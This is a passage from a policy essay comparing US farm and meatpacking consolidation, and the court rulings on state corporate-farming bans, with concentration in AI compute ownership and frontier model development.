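Another measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share, so large firms count more heavily. In 2021 it was 1,687 for steers and heifers and 1,371 for hogs. Four equal firms with 81 percent between them would alone produce 4 × 20.25², or 1,640, so the four biggest beef packers must be roughly similar in size. Federal merger guidelines issued in 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and beef packing had been at 1,878 in 2019.

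National figures understate the concentration farmers face, because live animals can't travel far. Most ranchers and hog farmers have two to four possible buyers. Almost 22 percent of chicken growers have only one company in their area, and another 30 percent have two.

State limits on farms could hardly have prevented this. Iowa's ban was in force the whole time beef packing was concentrating, and Initiative 300 was in force for most of it. Neither stopped a packer from building bigger slaughterhouses and buying most of the cattle in its region. A law that kept cloud companies from owning AI developers could likewise leave the cloud companies as large as before and free to set conditions in their contracts with developers.

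Banning packers from owning livestock can also hurt farmers who want to compete with them. If a group of ranchers builds its own slaughterhouse, it becomes a packer that owns cattle and so falls under the ban. Iowa exempted farmers' cooperatives from its ban, but opponents then used that exemption as one of their main arguments against the law in court.

### Lower costs and weaker farmers

Supporters of contracts and large packers point to lower costs. USDA Economic Research Service (2007) estimated that higher productivity on hog farms had probably contributed to a 30 percent fall in the price farmers received. Most of the productivity gain came from larger farms and better technology, and contracts may have helped some farmers expand. Cheaper production also helped US pork exports grow from 420 million pounds in 1992 to 7.3 billion in 2020. But lower hog prices mainly benefit people who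 buy pork. Farmers whose costs hadn't fallen were worse off, and many quit. The number of US farms with hogs fell by 82 percent between 1982 and 2022, while the number of hogs rose by 37 percent, according to 3tres3's *Trends in the U.S. hog industry's structure* (2026).

Evidence from the 1980s and 1990s suggests that large beef packing plants left cattle prices higher than they would have been with smaller, less efficient plants. MacDonald reviews studies that mostly found packers using their market power to pay less for cattle. But larger plants also cut processing costs, which made beef cheaper, increased sales and raised the demand for cattle by enough to outweigh the effect of the packers' market power.

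That changed after 2015. The gap between what packers paid for cattle and what they received for the beef rose to two or three times its earlier average, and higher costs explain only a small part of the increase. MacDonald attributes the rise to packers running out of spare capacity, because a packer running overtime has less reason to pay extra for another truckload of cattle than one with idle workers and equipment. In 2015 the industry could have processed about 8 percent more cattle than it did, and a year later it was running above its designed capacity.

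High profits attracted competitors. By early 2024, companies had announced seven new beef plants and four expansions, which together could slaughter about 13 percent as many steers and heifers as were slaughtered in 2022. Groups of ranchers and cattle feeders backed most of the new plants, and USDA offered grants of up to $25 million each. But a plant that can slaughter 1,500 cattle a day costs about $300 million, and the new plants are smaller than the biggest existing ones, so they may have higher costs per animal.

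The new plants are also opening at a bad time for packers. Cattle slaughter in 2025 was 13 percent below its 2022 peak, according to Drovers' *Beef Packing Industry 2025*, and a plant in Lexington, Nebraska, that could handle more than a million cattle a year is closing. If MacDonald is right about capacity, packers should now be bidding harder for cattle. The Justice Department is still investigating beef prices and in September 2026 extended the inquiry to eight grocery retailers (Williams, 2026, *DOJ expands beef price investigation to eight major grocery retailers*).

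Farmers complain less about average contract prices than about how little bargaining power a grower has once the barn is built. A company that knows the grower has a loan to repay and nobody else to work for can offer worse terms at renewal. Al Davis, a Nebraska senator who opposed the repeal, told Douglas that growers have to take whatever price the company offers. Growers can also find it hard to check their pay. Many chicken companies pay them according to how their flocks compare with their neighbors', although the company supplies the chicks and feed that affect the result.

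Some farmers who stay independent sell under formulas based on the reported cash price. If packers negotiate the price of only one hog in a hundred, a few sales can move that price. The industry has been switching to formulas based on wholesale pork prices, which a few hog sales can't distort as easily.

Rules on how companies treat growers can address some of these complaints without breaking up the companies, but they are easier to reverse than a plant closure or a merger. In July 2026, USDA postponed a rule on how chicken companies pay growers and proposed rescinding two others under the 1921 act (Inklebarger, 2026, *Watchdog group blasts USDA move to roll back poultry and livestock protections*). The American Farm Bureau Federation and the National Farmers Union want to keep the protections, which they say help shield growers from retaliation (Martin, 2026, *Farm Advocates Defend Livestock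 Fairness Rules*).

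## Why did courts strike down the strictest laws?

Voters wrote the strictest corporate-farming laws into the constitutions of Nebraska and South Dakota. State legislators couldn't change these laws on their own, but federal judges could still strike them down because state constitutions must comply with federal law. For decades judges upheld the bans. In 2003, challengers began to win by arguing that the laws favored local people over outsiders. Judges still accepted protecting family farms as a legitimate goal, but they objected to how the laws pursued it.

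### Early challenges

In *Asbury Hospital v. Cass County* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected every constitutional argument from the Minnesota hospital that North Dakota forced to sell its farmland. The Court held that a corporation was not a "citizen" whose privileges a state had to respect, that acquiring land did not give the hospital a contract with the state, and that the hospital had no right to recover its original investment. At the time, a state could exclude out-of-state corporations entirely, so North Dakota only had to give the hospital a fair chance to sell the land at its current value.

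The hospital also relied on the equal protection clause, which limits how a state may treat one group differently from another. It objected that the ban exempted companies that dealt in farmland and cooperatives made up mostly of farmers. The U.S. Supreme Court found no violation. The hospital did not invoke the Commerce Clause, so the justices did not rule on the argument that later succeeded.

MSM Farms, a Nebraska company with unrelated shareholders, bought farmland in 1988 and sued to overturn Initiative 300. It argued that the ban was irrational because families could still accumulate as much land as they liked. The argument failed in court, though economists' later findings on feedlots gave it some support. In *MSM Farms, Inc. v. Spire* (1991), the Eighth Circuit asked only whether voters could rationally have believed that the ban might protect family farming. The court wrote, "Whether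 in fact the law will meet its objectives is not the question."

The Eighth Circuit is the federal appeals court for seven states, six of which had corporate-farming laws. After *MSM Farms*, equal protection was a poor basis for challenging any of those laws.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer that states may not obstruct that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause, and judges apply it through two tests.

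The first test is for discrimination, meaning that a state favors its own businesses over out-of-state ones. A challenger can show this from a law's wording, purpose or effect. The state then loses unless it proves that it had no other way to serve a legitimate local interest. The second test, called the *Pike* test after a 1970 Supreme Court case, applies to laws that don't discriminate. A challenger has to show that the law's burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

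The choice of test often decides the case, because it determines who has to prove what:

| Challenge | What the challenger must prove | What the state must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Equal protection, for ordinary economic laws | No rational person could expect the law to serve a legitimate purpose | Nothing |
| Commerce Clause, discrimination | The law favors in-state interests | No nondiscriminatory alternative would work |
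| Commerce Clause, undue burden | The burden clearly outweighs the local benefits | Nothing |

### South Dakota's drafters

Thirteen plaintiffs challenged South Dakota's Amendment E. Two were local feedlot companies that fattened other people's cattle. The amendment's ban on corporate farming covered owning cattle in a feedlot, so the two companies expected to lose their corporate customers and go out of business. The judges let them sue because they stood to lose money, even though the ban applied to their customers.

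In *South Dakota Farm Bureau, Inc. v. Hazeltine* (2003), the Eighth Circuit struck down the amendment because its purpose was discriminatory, without deciding whether its wording or effect was too. The campaign's leaders had warned, in a statement the state sent to voters, of profits being "skimmed out of local economies and into the pockets of distant corporations." The drafters called their sessions "hog meetings," and one person involved in the drafting testified that supporters had wanted a law to stop Murphy and Tyson, the two out-of-state hog companies.

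The judges also took the way the law was drafted as indirect evidence that its real aim was to exclude outsiders. The drafting committee had studies linking industrialized farming to poverty, but no forecast of what would happen if the state shut corporations out. Its secretary could not explain the effects of the state's existing environmental rules. When an outside expert asked if such a complete barrier to investment was a good idea, the committee went ahead with it.

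That inference is weak, because people often campaign for laws without commissioning forecasts, and these drafters were hurrying to act before the hog companies built their barns. The direct evidence is stronger but still ambiguous, because Murphy and Tyson were outsiders but were also the companies with plans to expand. The trial judge had thought it impossible to know what thousands of voters intended, but the Eighth Circuit looked at the drafters' intent instead. The amendment's supporters failed to get a rehearing by the full court, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2004.

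South Dakota could still have saved the amendment by showing that nothing else would work. The judges suggested several alternatives, including supervising contracts between companies and farmers, enforcing stricter pollution rules, and limiting the number of livestock a farmer could feed in an area, however the farmer's business was organized. The last of these is a size cap, which would have addressed consolidation more directly than the amendment did.

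### Nebraska's exemption for families

Six people with interests in Nebraska farms and ranches sued over Initiative 300. Terrence Schumacher lived in Boulder, Colorado, and owned farmland in five Nebraska counties. He wanted to put it in a company that would protect him from personal liability, but neither he nor any relative lived on the land or worked it every day. Jim Jones, a rancher and former state senator, started out by buying shares in a company with an unrelated older farmer. The amendment prevented his son from making a similar arrangement in 1988.

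A family company qualified for the exemption only if at least one family member lived on the farm or took part in its daily labor and management. In *Jones v. Gale* (2006), the Eighth Circuit held that this condition discriminated on its face because it favored Nebraskans and people who lived close enough to commute. The court rejected the state's argument that a Colorado family could qualify by living on its Colorado farm, partly because the ballot had described the exempt companies as "Nebraska" family farm corporations.

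The judges also found that Nebraska's ban had a discriminatory purpose. Supporters' television advertisements had urged voters to send a message to "those rich out-of-state corporations." The state defended the ban as a way to prevent absentee ownership and harm to rural society. The judges replied that regulation might deal with absentee owners, and that the state had described the harm to rural society too vaguely for anyone to judge alternatives to a ban. Existing research on farms and towns mostly compared places with large and small farms, so it could not show that only a ban on outsiders would help.

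The legal problem came from only 26 words, which appeared twice in the amendment. Without them, Nebraska would still have had a workable ban with an exemption for family companies. But the amendment had no clause preserving the rest if a court struck down one part, and the judges could not be sure that voters would have passed it without those words. They struck down the whole amendment, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2007.

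### The disability ruling

In *Jones v. Gale* (2005), Judge Laurie Smith Camp of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska had also found that Initiative 300 violated the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a federal law that bars state governments from discriminating against disabled people. The Nebraska Supreme Court had interpreted "labor" in the amendment as physical work. Two of the plaintiffs, Shad Dahlgren and Todd Ehler, could not do daily physical labor on a farm. Dahlgren could not live on one either, because he needed access to medical care. Ehler could have done so only by giving up a job elsewhere that accommodated his disability.

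Officials might ordinarily have let the two men hire someone to live on the land and work it, but they had no power to waive a requirement in the state constitution. Smith Camp ruled that the amendment was invalid because it conflicted with the federal act. The Eighth Circuit did not rule on this point because it had struck down the amendment on other grounds. In *Hazeltine*, it had thrown out a similar ruling against Amendment E because the trial judge revived the disability claim only after the trial, when the state could no longer present evidence against it.

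Smith Camp rejected the equal protection claim, finding that Nebraska could rationally prefer families who lived on their farms, although the exemption favoring them was invalid under another clause of the Constitution.

### Who counts as an outsider?

Smith Camp also noted that Initiative 300 excluded Nebraskans who lived too far from their own land to commute. An Omaha family with a farm in the far west of the state might not qualify, while a Colorado family just across the state line could qualify by driving to its Nebraska farm every day.

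Schutz (2009), in *Nebraska's Corporate-Farming Law and Discriminatory Effects under the Dormant Commerce Clause*, uses that difference to criticize the Eighth Circuit. If outsiders are people who live in other states, the amendment barred some outsiders and some insiders and allowed some of each. Schutz argues that the law therefore did not discriminate on its face, and at most could have discriminated in its effects. He accepts that the option of living on the farm was discriminatory, since anyone who lives on a Nebraska farm is a Nebraskan, but he does not think the option of working there was. The stakes were large because the nine states with corporate-farming laws contained about a third of US farmland.

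Schutz has the stronger argument about the amendment's wording, which never mentioned where a farmer came from. But a law can discriminate against out-of-state businesses even if it also hurts some in-state ones. In 1951 the Supreme Court struck down a rule in Madison, Wisconsin, that required milk sold there as pasteurized to come from a plant within five miles of the city's center. The rule excluded dairies elsewhere in Wisconsin as well as those in Illinois. Schutz's reading also doesn't rebut the Eighth Circuit's second ground, the evidence of the amendment's purpose.

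### North Dakota's repair

The North Dakota Farm Bureau and others sued over the state's corporate farming law in 2016. Its exemption for family companies covered only "domestic" ones. The attorney general said the word meant American, but in 2018 Judge Daniel Hovland ruled that it meant companies organized under North Dakota law. The exemption therefore discriminated against families from other states, and North Dakota conceded that such an exemption could not pass the strict test. Hovland ordered the state to open the exemption to out-of-state family companies and left the rest of the law in force. Groups on both sides welcomed the ruling, according to the Minot Daily News article *Groups like corporate farm law ruling for different reasons* (2018).

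Two differences from Nebraska helped North Dakota's law survive. North Dakota required someone to live on the farm or operate it, but since 1982 the state had accepted that an owner could operate a farm by managing it from elsewhere, so Hovland found that the requirement did not favor local residents. The ban had also existed for 49 years before the legislature added the family exemption, so it could stand without the faulty wording.

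Hovland found no discriminatory purpose either. Before creating the exemption in 1981, legislators collected a report from the state tax department and analyses by an attorney and an Iowa State University professor. Amendment E's drafters had little comparable material. A legislature that studies its options before acting may be in a stronger position in court, even though judges don't decide whether its policy is wise.

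In both Nebraska and North Dakota, the discriminatory wording was in the exemption for families. A ban on every corporation, such as North Dakota's original 1932 law, treats local and outside companies alike. Exempting families made the laws easier to pass but also easier to challenge in court. A state that limited ownership of AI data centers but exempted its own start-ups would have the same problem.

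### What the pork case changed

In 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) explains that the ban applies wherever the pigs are raised. Farms in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat, so most of the cost fell outside California. Two farm groups sued but conceded that the law did not discriminate, according to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Limits Challenges to State Laws and Regulatory Authority*.

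Instead, they argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected any such general rule. The groups also argued that the law failed the *Pike* test, and lost that claim five to four. Three of the five justices in the majority thought judges had no sensible way to weigh pork producers' costs against Californians' moral objections. But six justices wanted to keep some form of the *Pike* test, so challengers can still use it.

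*Ross* did not change the discrimination test, so it would not have saved Amendment E or Initiative 300. It helps states whose rules apply equally to in-state and out-of-state companies, even when most of the affected companies are elsewhere. An AI law could easily fit that description, because most states have no frontier developer, and a limit on frontier developers in those states would affect only out-of-state companies.

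An older case suggests that such a limit could survive. In the 1970s Maryland barred oil producers and refiners from running gas stations, after a state survey found that the stations they ran had received favorable treatment during the 1973 fuel shortage. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), even though Maryland had no producers or refiners of its own, partly because out-of-state companies that didn't produce or refine oil could still run stations there.

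The purpose test can still defeat a similar law. In 2025, Arkansas barred pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for insurers, from owning pharmacies. A federal judge blocked the law that July, before it took effect. According to the legal citation database Go Syfert, he found its legislative history "brimming with protectionist rhetoric," the same phrase *Hazeltine* had used about Amendment E. If a state limited AI companies' ownership of data centers, speeches about keeping Silicon Valley out could put the law at risk, even if its text treated every company alike.

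The safest state rule would apply to every owner above a stated size, with no exemption for in-state residents or companies. It should also include a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. This advice is an inference from cases about farms, pork and gasoline. Such a rule would be less likely to be struck down for discriminating against out-of-state owners, but it could still fail the *Pike* test or conflict with federal law.

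### Congress can do what states cannot

The dormant Commerce Clause restrains only the states. Congress could ban corporate farming nationally, or bar cloud companies from owning frontier developers, without facing this objection. It could even favor people who live near the property, as it did in the Reclamation Act of 1902, which limited subsidized water to owners who lived on their land or nearby. That condition was much like the one that led a court to strike down Initiative 300. Congress can also authorize states to pass discriminatory laws that the clause would otherwise forbid, as it has done for insurance. Other constitutional protections, such as the right to compensation when the government takes property, still apply.

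Congress can also use this power to override conflicting state laws under the Supremacy Clause, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law can do this expressly, but even without an express provision, a state law is invalid if nobody can comply with both laws or if it obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Smith Camp found that the ADA overrode Initiative 300, even though Congress did not write the ADA with farm ownership in mind.

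Federal officials have made a more deliberate effort to block state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove a revised version of that provision. In December President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

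An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge. *Ross* makes that harder if the task force's only complaint is that a state law affects developers elsewhere. The task force would have a much better case with evidence that a state favors its own companies.

The order also called for a federal bill to override state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. Such a law could override a state limit on frontier developers even if the state had written it neutrally. But the order said the proposal should not override otherwise lawful state rules on AI compute and data-center infrastructure, apart from general changes to permitting. Under that approach, a state cap on the data-center capacity one company may own would be more likely to survive than a state limit on training models. Congress does not have to follow the order, so protection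 for state compute rules would depend on the statute's wording.

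## How concentrated is AI, and does it concentrate for the same reasons as farming?

Some stages of the AI industry are much more concentrated than others, and a limit on owning data centers would apply to a different stage than a limit on training frontier models. Most public estimates of how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it come from one research group, Epoch AI, which relies on company disclosures and analysts' reports. Its *AI Chip Owners* converts every kind of chip into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as much arithmetic at peak speed.

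### From chips to users

Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and chips designed by Google and Amazon supply most of the rest, Epoch AI estimated in early 2026. These shares include compute built up over several years, so they lag behind current sales. Google's chips are gaining quickly. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so Broadcom shipped about a tenth of that total in three months. But Google and Nvidia both depend on the same few factories, above all TSMC's, so Google's gains don't make chip manufacturing less concentrated.

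By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI found that Google had the most, mainly because of the chips it designs itself. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Most of the remaining owners are smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

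The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index allows a rough comparison with meatpacking. Epoch AI puts Google's share at about a quarter and Meta's at about 10 percent, which leaves about 36 percent for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together. Google and Meta contribute 25² + 10², or 725. The other three add between 432, if they are equal in size, and about 750, if one is nearly as large as Google. The total is roughly 1,150 to 1,500, plus a little for the smaller owners. That is similar to hog packing, at 1,371, and below the federal guidelines' threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

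A company can own a lot of compute without having a large share of the market for renting it. Google and Meta use much of their compute themselves, and Meta has no cloud business, so fewer large companies rent out compute than own it. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes the cloud market as dominated by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

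Capital spending figures are larger but less useful for measuring concentration. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a total of up to about $740 billion in 2026, based on the company plans in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Epoch AI expected all AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year. Dividing the first figure by the second wouldn't give a market share, because the companies' plans include spending unrelated to AI. Total spending also doesn't measure concentration, which would stay the same if every company doubled its budget. The totals do show how much money a new owner would need to matter.

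Among frontier developers, the best available measure is how much compute each one uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
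| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's main scenario, which allows three months to install chips, has about 16 million running at that point, which would put the developers' share at 38 percent. If installation took six months, only 12 million would have been running, and their share would be about half. Much of the remaining capacity ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements, or served smaller AI companies.

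Cloud partners own virtually all of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In contract hog farming the grower pays for the building, but in AI the cloud company does, while the developer owns the model and commits to renting the chips for years.

Use of compute is becoming more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if they started at 20 percent and their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would grow by a third each year and pass 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and growth that fast would soon cost more than the economy could easily supply. But their share was still rising in late 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute was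 growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of new chips sold was growing about 2.5-fold.

No comparable shares exist for users. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users (*DevDay 2026 Recap*). The next month, Alphabet announced that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users (PPC Land, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*). One company counts by the week and the other by the month, and many people use both products, so these figures don't show whether the two companies together have most of the market or much less.

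### What a bushel costs and what a user costs

Farms can grow a great deal without any of them coming to dominate a market, and costs help explain why. Suppose a set of machinery costs $200,000 a year and can work up to 2,000 acres of corn. Other costs are $600 an acre, and an acre yields 200 bushels. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical of crops:

| Acres | Sets of machinery | Cost per bushel |
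|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | $5.00 |
| 1,000 | 1 | $4.00 |
| 2,000 | 1 | $3.50 |
| 4,000 | 2 | $3.50 |
| 20,000 | 10 | $3.50 |

A 500-acre farm struggles to stay in business, but a 2,000-acre farm can produce corn as cheaply as one ten times its size. Buyers treat corn from all these farms as the same product, so none can charge extra. Machinery keeps getting bigger, which raises the acreage at which costs level out. Farms therefore keep growing, but thousands of them can still compete.

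An AI company pays to develop a model and then pays again whenever someone uses it. Its average cost is

cost per user = (development cost / number of users) + cost of serving one user

In an essay arguing that the industry is competitive, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, use rough figures of $1 billion for training a model like GPT-5 and $5 billion for serving ChatGPT's 900 million users. That works out to about $5.56 a user for serving. Their $1 billion covers only the training run, though, and developers spend heavily on experiments first. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI found that it divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users. That suggests about $8 billion for each. The table compares the average annual cost per user if development costs $1 billion or $8 billion:

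| Users | Development $1 billion, serving $5.56 a user | Development $8 billion, serving $8.89 a user |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | $116.67 | $897.78 |
| 90 million | $16.67 | $97.78 |
| 900 million | $6.67 | $17.78 |
| 1.8 billion | $6.11 | $13.33 |

An AI company's average cost keeps falling however large it gets, unlike a farm's. A company with 9 million users could not match the price charged by one with 900 million unless it spent much less on developing its model.

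How much competition adds to costs depends on which column's development cost is used. With the lower one, one company could serve 1.8 billion people for $11 billion, while two companies with 900 million each would spend $12 billion in total, or 9 percent more. With the higher one, one company would spend $24 billion and two would spend $32 billion, or 33 percent more. The actual waste may be smaller, because part of the research is for later models and a company content to follow the leaders can skip much of it.

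Meatpacking resembles AI more than farming does, because large slaughterhouses, like AI models, are expensive to build. But a slaughterhouse can process only so many cattle before the company needs another plant, while an AI company can serve more people with the same trained model by adding chips.

AI models are also less interchangeable than corn. Goldstein and Salib point out that some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, and that one may be better at coding and the other at mathematics. They think customers may keep paying for several models, which would prevent any one company from taking the whole market. These differences also let each company charge more than it could if its product were identical to its rivals'.

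### Land stays put, compute does not

Because the amount of farmland is nearly fixed, an owner who bought ten percent of a county's land decades ago and kept it still has ten percent today. An owner of AI compute has to keep buying to maintain its share. The world's stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a company that started the year with ten percent and added nothing would have ended it with a little over three percent. Leads in AI can disappear quickly, but only the richest companies can afford to keep up, which for now favors the biggest owners.

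Control of compute can also change hands by contract, without moving any chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents built by its rival xAI (now SpaceXAI), and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. The deal would not change a count of compute by owner, but it would shift a count by user by about half of what SpaceXAI was using a few months earlier. Farmers rent land too, but a tenant has to work it where it is and under local law.

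Companies can rent only so much compute in the short run, because data centers need electricity and take time to build. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. In symbols, if C(Q) is the cost of supplying a quantity Q, then

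C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Both columns of the AI cost table meet this definition, because a second company always has to repeat the development cost. A railroad is the textbook case, since a second track beside the first costs a lot and adds little benefit. People disagree about how large the repeated cost is relative to the AI market, and whether that ratio will change.

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They believe the first three are concentrated, because a few well-established companies control them. New applications appear all the time, which makes the industry look open, but they all depend on those three layers. Narechania had argued in 2022 that machine learning has the features of a natural monopoly, because its average cost falls with every query and a popular product collects data from its users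 that makes it better and so more popular.

The two authors also argue that AI is not changing too fast to regulate. They say the products change but the underlying structure is fairly stable, and that waiting gives the companies time to entrench themselves in the economy and in politics.

Goldstein and Salib answer that an AI company can follow the leader cheaply. A model's performance rises slowly with the compute used to train it, roughly as a power law:

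performance = k × compute^a

They don't give a value for a, but 0.1 fits their statement that doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. With that value, doubling performance would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still reach 10⁻⁰·¹, or 79 percent, of the leader's performance.

Recent models fit the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used less than a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of model capability, compared with 150 for GPT-5. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but unless it is far too high, Kimi K2.5 used much less compute.

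Training methods also keep improving. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. But the cost of training the newest models has been rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At these rates, if a frontier model cost $100 million, a newcomer could match it two years later for about $12.5 million, but a new frontier model would cost about $1.2 billion. The industry could therefore have many followers and very few frontier developers.

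Goldstein and Salib think user data matters less than it used to. Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This depends more on good problems and good ways to check the answers than on having many customers. They concede that user data could become important again if AI has to learn practical trades by directing people.

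In 2017 Google had the money and the data centers, and its researchers had just invented the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it, but they did so with money and rented compute from large technology companies. Their success is evidence that new developers can enter the market, but it doesn't show that they can do so independently of the companies that own the data centers.

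The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because Goldstein and Salib confine their argument to models. They leave out how a company can use its position in chips or cloud computing to gain an advantage in models, and they accept that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated. Several developers could compete fiercely while all depending on the same few owners of compute. The evidence favors Goldstein and Salib on models that are a few months old, and Narechania and Sitaraman on compute. The evidence on frontier models is less clear, since few companies can pay to develop them but the lead has changed hands several times.

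Goldstein and Salib add that some market power may be useful. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to push them but can still profit from what they invent. On that view, a few frontier developers with followers close behind are near the ideal. This argument concerns the speed of innovation, so it will matter less to anyone whose main concern is who controls the resulting technology.

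### Falling prices and open models

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates thirteenfold. Both rates are much faster than any price in agriculture has fallen, and the drop is good for customers.

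The fall in prices is weaker evidence of competition, because a company with no rivals would also cut its prices somewhat if its costs collapsed. To tell these two cases apart, economists would have to compare prices with costs, as they did for beef. The fall also applies to a fixed level of performance, while customers often want the best models. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on difficult tests has come from models that cost more to use. Prices for compute haven't fallen along with prices for models, and compute grew scarcer in 2026.

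Open-weight models put more direct pressure on the leaders. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run it without paying the developer for each use. How much pressure depends on how far behind they are, and the estimates differ with the test:

- Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.
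- For hacking skills, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. An analysis by the UK government's AI institute had found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
- *How far behind are open models* compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private.

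The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Eight to ten months would still be a short monopoly by the standards of most industries, and much shorter than the twenty years a patent lasts.

Customers, however, seem to pay a lot for a lead of a few months. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when open-weight models were only months behind. China's six leading AI companies, several of which publish their models, earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Chinese companies also have limited access to chips and face distrust from foreign customers, and revenue understates how much people use open-weight models, because anyone can run them without paying their makers. Still, the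 leaders' rapid sales growth would be hard to explain if models a few months behind were nearly as good.

Narechania and Sitaraman call open-source AI an imperfect substitute for other competition. An open-weight model removes the developer's control over price, but whoever runs it still needs chips, and may well rent them from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Farmers given free seed would have a similar problem if a few landlords owned most of the land.

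### Would more developers be better?

Supporters of laws against farm consolidation mostly assumed that more owners were better. People disagree about whether this is true of AI, partly because its dangers may depend on how many companies build it.

Narechania and Sitaraman expect concentration in AI to raise prices and hold back companies that build on the technology. They also worry that a few companies could gain outsized influence over the information people see, and that the wealth these companies earn would add to their political power. A failure at a single company or factory could also damage critical infrastructure. Much of their argument would hold even if AI were cheap, just as Goldschmidt's argument about Arvin did not depend on the price of food.

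The opposing argument is that fewer competitors may be safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and adding teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. OpenAI, now one of the main competitors, once held a similar view. Its 2018 charter warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to building such an AI first.

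The model is theoretical, and nobody can test it by experiment. It also doesn't show that the present number of developers is safe. Two companies that fear each other may race as hard as six would, so a law that reduced the number of developers might not slow the rest down.

A more practical reason to prefer a small number of companies is that they are easier to oversee. The USDA office that oversees packers had 108 employees in 2022, about one for every 54 businesses. A regulator with the same staff could assign more than twenty people to each of the five developers in Epoch AI's table. But those developers would be far richer than the regulator and able to lobby against it, a danger Narechania and Sitaraman describe, so they might be harder to control.

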